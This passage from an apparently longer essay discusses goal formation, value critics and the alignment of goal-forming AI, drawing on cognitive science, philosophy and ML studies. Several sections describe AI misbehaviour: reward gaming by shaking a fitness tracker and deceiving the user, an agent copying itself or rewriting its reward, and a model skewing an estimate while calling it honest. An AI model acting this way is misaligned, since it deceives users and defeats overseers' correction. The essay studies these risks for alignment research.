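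All three replies depend on the assumption that the original reward stays fixed while goals vary. The reward does stay fixed in most programs, because a designer wrote it into the code. Whether it stays fixed in people is an empirical question.

### Rewards that people adopt with a goal

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) tested how people learn from rewards that exist only because of a goal. University students had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images that had no meaning outside the task. One was labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal, and a correct answer made the goal image appear.

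The students learned from these images, so a label was enough to turn a meaningless picture into a reward. But even when a block had only one goal image, the 54 students in the first experiment were roughly 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate than when they learned from points. Accuracy fell further as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four.

In a second experiment, with 51 students, the outcomes were eight geometric figures. In some blocks a single feature, such as being filled in, identified the goals. In others the students had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned the keys better with the simple rule, although both kinds of block had the same number of goal figures, shown equally often. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people try to compress a goal into a short rule for what counts as success. The rule can then move into long-term memory,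 which frees working memory for the rest of the task. They have not yet modelled how people form such a rule. The students who learned better also recognised goal images faster, but this is only a correlation, and the better learning may have caused the faster recognition.

Two further experiments bear more directly on whether reward stays fixed. When the same images served as goals throughout, the students came to prefer these initially neutral images to the nongoal images. When an image was sometimes the goal and sometimes the nongoal, the students learned less well, even though the labels on each trial gave them all the information they needed. Apparently, an image kept some of the value it had gained when it was the goal.

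So the assumption is too simple for people, whose goals can create new rewards that outlast a single trial. But the students accepted these goals because an experimenter asked them to, in a study they had joined for course credit, not because they valued the images. The experiments show only that some rewards come from goals, and Molinaro and Collins did not test goals that people set for themselves.

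The circle then becomes a loop in time, in which today's rewards influence which goal a person picks, and that goal influences tomorrow's rewards. In their earlier review, Molinaro and Collins accept that their theory is circular in this way and suggest that the loop may explain real behaviour, such as how people develop lasting interests. It may also explain addiction, if a drug increases reward, which raises the value of getting the drug and leads the person to pursue it again.

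A loop of this kind is logically consistent, but it can mislead the person in it. Suppose that playing the piano and playing chess each bring a reward of 1, plus another 1 if getting better at that activity is the person's current goal. Someone who happens to start with the piano and makes it their goal gets 2 from playing it and 1 from an occasional game of chess, so they conclude that the piano suits them better. Someone who started with chess concludes the opposite. Both remember their rewards accurately, but neither knows that the other activity would also bring a reward of 2 if it were their goal. Either could discover this by making the other activity their goal for a while.

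### Telic states

Amir and colleagues propose that an agent's goal determines both how it divides up the world and which parts it prefers, so the agent does not first describe the world and then evaluate it. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A telic state (from the Greek for "end") is a set of distributions that the goal ranks as equal. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes there as a single state. If they also want coffee on the way, the six routes fall into two states, those that pass the café, which they prefer, and those that do not.

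This gives them another way to choose between goals, by how usable a description of the world each one produces. A chess novice whose goal is checkmate divides the possible games into wins and other results, which does not help them choose their third move. The goal of controlling the centre gives them a description they can act on. Amir and colleagues call the relevant property telic-controllability. A goal has it if the agent can get from any of the goal's telic states to any other with behaviour simple enough for the agent to learn.

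In one simulation, an agent wanders at random along a line by default and wants to be able to finish in a region on the left or one on the right. Its behaviour can differ from the default by at most one bit, a unit that here measures how different two patterns of behaviour are. The agent can learn to favour the right-hand region when it is centred at 2, but if the region moves to 2.5, the necessary change exceeds the limit. The agent can still get there by adding a state in between. Once it has learned to reach that state, its new behaviour becomes the default, and the far region is within one bit of it.

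The proposal stops the regress, because almost any agent benefits from a goal it can work with, but it cannot determine which outcomes are worth having. Suppose one baker ranks possible shops from the happiest customers to the unhappiest, and a malicious rival ranks them in reverse. Both treat the same shops as equal, so they have the same telic states and can move between them equally easily. Telic-controllability is therefore the same for a goal and its opposite. Something else has to determine which end of the ranking is better, and the original reward is the obvious candidate.

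### Goals as summaries of value

Rolf and Asada (2014) argue in *Where do goals come from?* that value comes before goals, which "do not themselves determine a desire, but rather describe it". In their view, a robot or an animal starts with rewards, may learn to estimate future ones, and then summarises them as goals, which are much simpler than the full pattern of reward. They don't count sunshine as a goal, because no action can bring it about, or "more reward", because nobody could ever finish achieving it.

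Their method, latent goal analysis, extracts goals from a reward function. Let r(c, a) be the reward for action a in context c. The method looks for a function h that turns the context into a goal and a function f that turns the action into an outcome, so that the reward is higher the closer the outcome is to the goal. With one number for each, the formula is

r(c, a) = −[h(c) − f(a)]² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

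The last two terms account for whatever the distance does not. Rolf and Asada show that this form can approximate any continuous reward or value function as closely as one likes.

The method was tested on about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where the task was to choose which of 49 news articles to promote to each visitor. Recommending articles by general popularity alone gave an estimated click rate 2.06 times that of random choice. When the method described each visitor's "goal" with five numbers, the rate rose to more than 2.25 times that of random choice. A standard technique needed eight numbers to exceed 2.15 times.

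The analysis does not give a unique answer, though. Suppose the reward is 2ca, so that in the context c = 3 an action of size a earns 6a. Here are two of the infinitely many ways to write this:

| Goal in this context | Outcome of the action | Reward | Action that reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | −(3 − a)² + 9 + a² = 6a | 3 |
| 6 | a/2 | −(6 − a/2)² + 36 + a²/4 = 6a | 12 |

Both versions give each action the same reward, but an agent that plans to reach its goal and then stops will choose an action of 3 with the first and 12 with the second. Rolf and Asada choose the version with the smallest leftover terms, which is sensible for a summary. But even knowing the reward for every action does not determine which state is the goal.

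If goals summarise values, the reasoning is no longer circular, and a goal is correct to the extent that it summarises those values well. The values themselves must still be correct, including those for outcomes unlike anything the agent has experienced.

### Outcomes that nobody can value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people cannot have such values for some outcomes. She argues that it is not rational to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, whichever way the person decides. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something about what it is like that you could not have learned any other way.

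The reconstruction in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* begins with what it calls the Knowledge Premise, the first step in this table:

| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| You can know what an experience is like only if you have had it | Perhaps, but you can still have evidence about it |
| If you do not know what it is like, you cannot determine its value | You can know how good or bad something is without knowing how it feels |
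| Without its value, you cannot choose rationally by comparing the options | You need only probabilities for the values it might have |

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes the result as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value" of the experience. A learned critic always supplies a value, because it returns a number for any input. If Paul is right, this is no advantage, because the number may not reflect the one feature that matters.

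Richard Pettigrew gives the third reply in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, where he treats uncertainty about one's own values like uncertainty about anything else. He has never eaten Vegemite, so he does not know how much he would value a slice of toast spread with it. But he can list the possible values, assign each a probability and calculate an average without knowing what Vegemite tastes like. In a later paper, Pettigrew named this the Fine-Graining Response, because it divides each possible state of the world into finer ones that also specify what the person values.

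The probabilities can come from surveying other people. Pettigrew imagines a survey in which 70% of a large sample put a high value on being a parent and 30% put a low value on it. If a high value is 10, a low value is 0, and a childless life is worth 6, then being a parent has the higher expected value, at 7.

Paul objects that such a choice is not authentic. Someone who decides by survey seems to follow the crowd instead of their own point of view, much like someone who obeys a moral code they do not believe in. Pettigrew answers that he uses the survey as evidence about himself. If he learned that the respondents differed drastically from him in everything else they valued, he would stop relying on the 70%. If people more like him split evenly, the expected value of parenthood would be 5, and he would choose to remain childless. Someone who was only deferring to the majority would have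 no reason to change their mind.

This seems to me to be a good answer for parenthood, which billions of people have experienced.

Surveying people who have lived through an outcome works less well when few or no people have. The average value a person calculates then depends entirely on the probabilities they started with, and someone who refuses to assign those probabilities may not be making a mistake.

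Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, trace Paul's conclusion to her understanding of transformative experience. They stress that the conclusion depends on what she regards as our culture's standard picture of rational choice. A person may be able to judge what an experience is worth without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never broken a leg does not know how it feels, but has excellent reason to think it would be bad. Parenthood is harder to judge because it mixes good and bad, and knowing roughly what it involves does not settle whether the good outweighs the bad.

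### Experiences that change the person who judges

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, quotes her remark that the problem is "doubly serious", because the experience can also change what a person prefers. Suppose someone now cares more about friends than family, and knows that adopting a child would reverse this:

| Whose values | Adopting | Not adopting |
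|---|---|---|
| The person's values now | 4 | 6 |
| Their values after adopting | 8 | 3 |

If they do not adopt, their values stay the same. They will later be glad of whichever choice they make, so asking which one they would regret does not help them decide.

Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of a person's values at different times. If there are only two times and the present has a weight of w, adopting is worth 4w + 8(1 − w) and not adopting is worth 6. A person who gives the present a weight of 0.4 should adopt, because adopting is then worth 6.4, but a person who gives it a weight of 0.6 should not, because adopting is then worth only 5.6.

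Pettigrew grants that this mostly restates the problem as a question about weights. Giving less weight to future selves with very different values seems reasonable for a left-wing voter, who need not vote for what a right-wing future self would want. But the same rule would lead a person considering adoption to reject parenthood just because parents value different things, which Pettigrew thinks is a mistake. Asking which values the person would prefer to have doesn't help either, because adopting may change that preference too. Amir and colleagues found the same regress in preferences about preferences.

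Giving all the weight to the later self is also a problem, because that self may approve of the change only because the change made it approve, and not because its life is good. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) describes a single chance to become a humane vampire, who drinks only the blood of farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already changed, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. People who took a pill that made them love counting blades of grass would recommend it just as warmly.

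In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people acquire new values gradually rather than in a single leap. Her example is a student who does not yet enjoy classical music but takes a music class because she wants to appreciate it. The student may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, but she knows that chocolate is the wrong reason to listen and that there is a better one she cannot yet fully grasp. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person is still acquiring. On her account, people usually become parents gradually too, as they spend time with other people's children and think about their own future.

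A gradual process gives a person more chances to correct mistakes. The baker could work Saturdays in someone else's shop, find that only some of what appealed about the job still does, and revise the plan. But gradual change is not always improvement, since people also join cults and develop addictions gradually. In Callard's account, the later self's understanding is the standard that the earlier self is trying to meet. This works if classical music really has a value to discover, but someone who doubts that would say the student has only changed her tastes on purpose.

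### When the agent's concepts change

The concepts that express a person's values may change even if the values stay the same. In a 2011 paper on what he called ontological crises, Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose values apply to the states in its world model. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those states, and the agent then has to translate its values to the new states before it can plan.

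Suppose the traveller from the tropics divides weather into two kinds, warm, worth 2, and cold, worth −3. At home, warm days have always been sunny and cold days cloudy. In the north, the traveller learns to treat temperature and sunshine separately, and meets a clear, freezing day. One way to value it is to treat it partly as a warm day and partly as a cold one, in whatever proportion best matches its effects. If washing dries by noon on 90% of warm days, 10% of cold ones and 60% of clear, freezing ones, the new kind of day counts as 62.5% warm. The result depends on what the traveller tries to match:

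| What the traveller matches | Share counted as warm | Value of a clear, freezing day |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0% | −3 |
| Sunshine | 100% | 2 |
| How often washing dries by noon (90%, 10%, now 60%) | 62.5% | 0.1 |
| How often people wear jackets (10%, 90%, now 80%) | 12.5% | −2.4 |

All four translations preserve the old values of warm and cold days exactly. De Blanc proposed looking for a translation that makes the old and new models behave as similarly as possible, but how similar they are depends on which behaviour we compare.

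In the earlier problem of bakeries and the sea, the agent could describe the combination but had no data on it. Here, the old values covered every state the traveller could describe. If the traveller's values rest on reward, a few clear, freezing days will show which translation is right, but no further experience can show this if the values are themselves the final standard.

Amir and colleagues draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. For example, various objects are all cups to someone who wants a drink. This suggests translating an old concept by asking what it was for. A laundry owner would match the drying times. The method fails when the purpose depended on the old concept. For example, someone who wants to lay a ghost to rest, and then learns that there are no ghosts,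 might decide to stop the noises in the attic, comfort the family, or drop the matter.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the same difficulty in a 2020 post on what he called the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, such as other people's happiness, which they infer rather than observe directly. A different model, in another person or a machine, may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to these things. Byrnes adds that a person cannot like or dislike something they have no concept of, even if they would enjoy it once they experienced it. Until they form the concept, they have no estimate of its value that could be right or wrong.

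### New ends or new means

If an agent adopts a high-scoring imagined state as a goal, it may want that state for its own sake, or only as a new route to things it already wanted. The second reading fits the definition of value better, since the rooms in the corridor had value only because they led to food.

Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm does not distinguish between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. A thought with a high value feels attractive whether the value comes from the thing itself or from what it leads to. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, reaching for the phone had acquired value of its own, and he did it without knowing why. He also points out that people often have to stop and think when asked whether they care that beautiful things exist where nobody will ever see them. If the brain labelled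 each desire as a means or an end, they could presumably answer right away.

The case against starts from what happens when a means stops working. Suppose that checking messages is worth 5 and γ = 0.9, so reaching for the phone has a learned value of 4.5, and then the messages stop for good. An agent that stores only the number, and corrects a tenth of its error each time, still values the reach at about 1.6 after ten reaches without a message. An agent that looks ahead values it at 0 as soon as it learns that the messages have stopped. Both agents gave the reach the same value beforehand, but only the first was treating it as something like an end. The distinction between means and ends can therefore be real even when the values are equal, because it lies in what each value depends on.

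People seem capable of both keeping a value after the reason for it is gone and dropping it. The habit of reaching for a phone can outlast its reason, just as the agents collected keys that were useless to them. But most people who want a train ticket lose interest in it at once when the trip is cancelled. Byrnes suggests that a machine could record where each value came from, though he does not know whether this would work.

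By the same test, if the baker wants the shop for independence, they should lose interest on learning that the lease would put a chain in charge of everything. If they don't, they now want the shop for itself, at least for now. The initial score alone gives no reason to expect this, but the years of pursuit might. Each time the baker thinks of the shop while making progress, the thought can gain value, just as a firm plan for cake comes to feel better than a daydream. The students' growing preference for their goal images also suggests this, but an hour with abstract pictures is weak evidence about a life's ambition.

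Compression may also produce new goals. Molinaro and Collins connect their findings with value capture, in which people gradually come to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer value it stood for. A baker who set out to run a shop the town would love may find it easier to track the length of the queue, and end up caring about that instead.

### What later reward can correct

If the baker's standards are still the same once the shop opens, temporal-difference errors will move the estimate towards the correct value.

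If the baker's standards have changed, the same errors can move the prediction the wrong way, judged by the original standards. Suppose the baker predicted that life in the shop would be worth 7, and by their new standards it turns out to be worth 9. By the standards they had when they signed the lease, it would be worth only 5, because they then cared more about free evenings with friends. The update treats the prediction as 2 too low, even though it was 2 too high by those earlier standards. The learning rule compares the prediction only with the reward that arrives, so the earlier standards have no effect on the update.

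Commitment can also affect how people interpret evidence. The review by Molinaro and Collins describes a theory in which people weigh costs and benefits cautiously before they adopt a goal, then become optimistic about achieving it. It cites an experiment in which people judged whether a blended image showed more of a face or more of a scene. They were paid for accuracy, but also received a bonus whenever a particular one of the two was correct, whatever they answered. Their judgements still leaned towards the one linked to the bonus.

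The baker can get some help from people who ran a seaside shop and then went back to ordinary jobs, since they have known both lives. A diary from before the lease would also preserve some of the baker's old standards. Neither source is neutral, because most former shopkeepers had a reason to leave, and the baker wrote the diary before ever running a shop. But the baker can still use them to discover that their standards have changed, which they cannot learn from their own rewards.

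## What this means for aligning agents that form their own goals

If an AI system found new goals by scoring imagined states, no programmer would have written those goals down. Anyone who wanted to align it, meaning to get it to pursue what its designers or users want, would need another way to influence its goals. The critic is an obvious place to try. Designers can copy the critic, test it on imagined states and change its weights, whereas the would-be baker can only partly recover what they valued before they signed the lease.

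### Human values as a critic's estimates

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain, argues in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that human values are largely the output of a reinforcement learning (RL) critic. On this view, a person values freedom because their brain links the concept of freedom to a high expected sum of future rewards. Herd applies the same idea to small, temporary aims, such as a programmer's aim of writing one function before the rest of the program. He suggests that such subgoals and lifelong values may lie on a continuum.

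Most of the good evidence comes from animals making short-term predictions. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's dopamine system starts to respond to the light. If food follows only half the time, the response is roughly half as large. Monkeys release dopamine when they are about to get information about an upcoming drink of water, even if the information doesn't affect the drink. Herd acknowledges that nobody has direct data on how this system handles abstract ideas, so applying these findings to a goal like freedom is an extrapolation.

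Four pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently had ten. Herd notes that people may therefore not be maximising any single quantity, because what they value depends on the order of their experiences.

A critic could help with alignment because it reduces a complicated thought to one number. An agent's actor and world model may contain a vast number of learned associations that nobody can interpret, but anyone can see which of two thoughts the critic scores higher. Researchers still have to choose the right inputs to compare, as Langosco and colleagues did when they tested the CoinRun critic on images with and without a coin.

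### Raising the value of a chosen concept

Herd's proposal starts with an agent that already understands a good deal about the world but is still under human control. The designers prompt it to think about something they want it to pursue, such as human flourishing. While the thought is active, they press what Herd calls the "set value to max" button, which increases the weights from all the active concepts to the critic. When the agent next compares plans, the ones it expects to lead to human flourishing score higher, so it chooses them. Over time the critic also trains the actor, and pursuing human flourishing becomes a habit. Byrnes has described a similar procedure, which he calls a "plan for mediocre alignment".

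The usual alternative is to reward good behaviour and guess what the agent has learned to value. Editing the critic would involve less guesswork, but it is hard to time. The designers have nothing to edit until the agent has a concept of human flourishing, and if they wait until it understands the world very well, they may no longer be able to control it.

The edit also affects every other concept active at the time. Suppose the critic is a weighted sum with all its weights at zero, and the thought of helping people activates "helping" at 1 and "gratitude" at 0.5. The designers set the value of this thought to 10, and the update changes each weight in proportion to how active its concept is. The new weights are 8 for helping and 4 for gratitude, since 8 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 10. A plan to flatter people might activate gratitude at 3 and helping not at all. It would score 12, so the agent would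 choose flattery over help. Herd grants that designers would still have to find the right concepts inside the agent and work out what they want it to pursue.

The critic's own learning rule can undo the edit too, because the edit changes the agent's values but not its rewards. If helping people brings none of the original reward, its value will fade with experience, just as the value of reaching for a phone fades after the messages stop. The designers could freeze the weight, but then experience could not correct a bad choice. They could instead reward the agent for helping, which would require a reliable way to detect help.

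### Whether people prefer what their critic would reward

A commenter on Herd's post objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, yet he does not prefer heroin. He argued that looking only at his reward circuitry would give a misleading picture of his values, because his aversion to heroin, which results from everything that has happened to him, is stored in the actor.

Herd replied that the critic evaluates the consequences of heroin as well as the high. Suppose a person's critic gives the high a value of 10 and the addiction that follows a value of −20. If the addiction comes one step later and γ = 0.9, the total is 10 − 18 = −8, and the person stays away. For someone who never thinks about addiction, the total is 10. On this account, the critic makes the decision in both cases, but the decision depends on which consequences the person imagines.

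Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate reward from value. Heroin would produce a large reward, but a person who has never taken it has never received that reward, and their critic can assign a low value to taking it. Byrnes (2025) describes addictive drugs this way in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He adds that some people change their own rewards to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram. The example fits Herd's thesis quite well, but it should worry designers, because an agent that plans with its critic may avoid the experiences its designers were relying on to correct that critic, or tamper with the reward itself.

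The commenter's point about the actor is harder to answer, because the CoinRun actor ran straight through the wall that its critic valued. Editing the critic would not have changed the actor's behaviour at once. Herd accepts that habits can bypass the critic until an action is over, and perhaps altogether. But he maintains that the critic trained those habits and supplies the estimates whenever a person compares predicted outcomes. An agent has no habit for reaching a state it has never been in, so editing the critic should work better on new goals than on old habits.

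### Daydreams, subgoals and drifting values

If thinking about freedom releases dopamine, a person could think about freedom all day. Another commenter doubted that a critic able to value any abstraction could avoid this problem. He thought the critic would need strong ties to basic survival to avoid it, and that even one tied to social approval could go wrong, as when members of a cult keep rewarding one another's beliefs.

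Herd answers that a critic can learn when a promising signal won't lead to a reward. Rodents can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it. Similarly, a person's critic could learn to discount thoughts when there are signs that the person is only imagining. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat is hungry by evening, and this lowers the value their critic assigns to daydreaming.

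The answer works well for meat, because hunger is hard to ignore. Herd extends it to a person who argues about freedom online for months and ends up with no job and no money, but in that case the signal comes slowly and it's unclear which belief it should correct. A machine whose designers have set the weight on "human flourishing" to the maximum may have no equivalent of hunger, and if they have also frozen that weight, disappointing outcomes can't lower it.

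Herd calls it "terrifyingly dangerous" to let a system choose its own subgoals, because no clear line separates them from final goals. Suppose an agent that values helping people learns that money makes helping easier. A designer who reads its critic then sees a high number for money, but not why it is high. Herd also sees advantages in allowing subgoals, because forbidding them would make the agent much less capable.

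He lists changes in values, and in the concepts they depend on, among the problems his proposal does not solve. An edited weight is attached to a pattern inside the network, so if further training changes the pattern that represents "helping people", the same weight may end up rewarding something else.

### The dispute over measured rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), focus on the reward instead of the critic. They expect powerful agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as health data, exam results, profit or energy use. No one measurement suits every user, so a neural network would select and combine them. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might compute a reward from their heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust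 the combination in response, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

Such measurements would give the agent's estimates some grounding, since a bad exam result can show that a prediction was wrong. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues that the plan would not make it safe. His first objection is specification gaming, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. For example, an agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker.

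Feedback from the user helps with this, up to a point. Suppose the reward adds up the steps recorded, in thousands, and the user's satisfaction:

| What the agent does | Steps | Satisfaction | Reward if satisfaction counts once | Reward if it counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 8 | 5 | 13 | 58 |
| Shakes the tracker, and the user finds out | 100 | −5 | 95 | 50 |
| Shakes the tracker, and the user does not find out | 100 | 5 | 105 | 150 |

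Giving satisfaction more weight makes coaching better than getting caught, as Silver and Sutton would hope, but it also makes successful deception more rewarding. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the story of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He suggests that a system that took human distress into account would change course as soon as its paperclips upset people, though he says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes replies that the agent could get a higher score by forcing people to send happier signals. A clever way of choosing among 100 measurements doesn't help either if every combination of them rewards something dangerous.

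His other objection would apply even if the reward were perfect. The agent uses its critic to choose plans, and reward corrects the critic only after the agent has acted. A single mistake can make that correction too late, for example if the agent copies itself to computers its designers don't control or rewrites its own reward function.

Byrnes predicts that these agents would be indifferent to human welfare and would cooperate only when it suited them. A person who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but may also feel inclined to do as others do. Byrnes attributes this inclination to innate social drives, which nearly all people have. Current language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent trained on heart rates and profits would have neither social drives nor human writing as a source of kindness. Byrnes thinks a suitable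 reward function probably exists, perhaps modelled on whatever makes kindness rewarding to people, but nobody yet knows how that works.

The prediction about indifference rests on an argument about how such agents would learn, and nobody has tested it on agents as capable as the ones it concerns. The objection about timing rests on a much weaker assumption, that the agent can do something irreversible before anyone reacts. Silver's answer is reasonable when harm builds up slowly, as it might with the first few thousand paperclips. Designers could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, but would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main benefit.

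### Asking people about imagined states

An agent that can imagine a state can also show it to someone before pursuing it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a method called ReQueST. The system first trains a world model on records of random behaviour. It then uses the model to invent short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions. An agent starts to act only after that, choosing plans by their predicted reward.

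The system searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the person. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe what each looked like in a car-racing game after training:

| What the system looks for | Why it asks about it | Example in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the networks | The label is likely to change their predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
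| High predicted reward | The networks may be overrating it | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe states are otherwise rare in the data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | The labels should cover a wide range of behaviour | The car stays still |

Searching for states with high predicted reward tends to find states whose reward is overestimated, an effect called the optimiser's curse. This is useful here because a person sees the overrated states before an agent acts on them.

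Each search maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the imagined behaviour, J(τ) measures how well it fits one of the four descriptions, and p(τ) is its probability according to the world model. A large λ keeps the questions realistic. A small λ allows stranger ones, which may reveal more but may also make no sense to the person answering.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal area on a flat map and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, so methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour never learned about the trap. They also learned to treat going further in the same direction, past the goal, as good. In the final test the agent started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. ReQueST had collected feedback on imagined positions all over the map, and it correctly classified every unsafe state without having visited one. Its agent never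 entered the trap, while agents trained with the other methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in the racing game and in a task that involved recognising kinds of handwritten digits missing from the training environment.

These results show that labels for imagined states can replace dangerous experience, at least in simple settings. But Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, programs that already knew the correct labels. The best λ also varied by task. On the map, the system had to be free to imagine positions it could not reach in training, whereas realistic questions worked best in the racing game. Random exploration to train the world model can also lead the agent into unsafe states, although designers could use safe demonstrations instead, and the same model can serve many later tasks. Leike and Reddy add that good world models are hard to get for complicated visual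 environments.

A real person would also have trouble judging new kinds of outcome. Anyone can label a trap on a map, but to label an imagined life by the sea, a person has to predict its worth, and may do so no better than the baker. Asking about single steps, such as getting up at four, makes this easier, but the overall plan can still go wrong if a label is wrong or the world model left something out.

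### Measured preferences in language models

Language models can compare outcomes they have never experienced, and researchers have used these comparisons to look for something like a value function. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer. "Prefer" here means only that a model picks one option more often than the other.

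They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or about 84%.

Larger models' choices fitted such scores better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity with a linear formula, which worked better for larger models. This gives some support to Herd's hope that designers could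 read an agent's values directly.

One of their tests measures something close to a value function in the sense used here. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations could each lead to a good or a bad ending. Suppose the first leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 7 and 2. In larger models, the utility of each starting situation was closer to the average utility of its endings, weighted by probability. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work made a promotion less likely, the match was much worse. The models seem to have relied partly on what they had learned about how the world usually works.

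Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although a model may deny such a preference if someone asks directly. The researchers then retrained a small model to match the votes of a citizens' assembly simulated by a language model. The small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This method resembles Herd's edit, but it trains the model's answers rather than changing a separate critic.

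### How stable these preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wording and labels, and after long passages of computer code. The utilities of the two models they tested this way, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stayed much the same. When a choice was close, however, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome was listed under that letter.

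The researchers interpret this as expressing indifference, so they average over both orders. A model that always answers "A" then scores 50% for each outcome. Averaging made the utilities fit better, which supports their interpretation, but answers that depend entirely on the order can also produce a stable average. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) likewise notes that answers of this kind are sensitive to labels and order, and averages over different versions of its questions.

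Answers to single moral questions can be far less stable. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on trolley problems, in which one person's death can save several others, and found differences of 69 to 100 percentage points between versions of the prompt. The study doesn't refute the utilities from *Utility Engineering*, which it did not test, but it is a reason not to read much into a model's answer to any one question.

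### From a preference to a goal

A consistent ranking could exist without influencing anything else a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some influence on free-form answers. When asked questions such as which painting it would save from a fire, a large model named the option with its highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the model only had to say what it would choose, not work towards that outcome.

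In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in its ranking. A panel of other language models compared the pieces without being told which outcome each would fund.

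| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Bigger gaps in utility did not help, nor did the prospect of saving 1,000 lives. A plain appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect better work. The stated outcome did affect the models, since a harmful one made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that preferences could act as incentives in other settings.

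Results from games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models expressed more concern for others and for the environment when asked directly than their choices in social dilemmas suggested. Tasks that a model has to carry out may be a better guide to its preferences than hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform them. They tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

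There is also evidence that a model's values can affect its work in ways the user did not request. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept lowering its estimate until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

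This result and Zhou and Ackerman's may both be right. The giraffe estimate alone determines where the money goes, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. The two studies also examined different values, and Betley and colleagues sometimes inferred a value from the same behaviour the value was supposed to explain.

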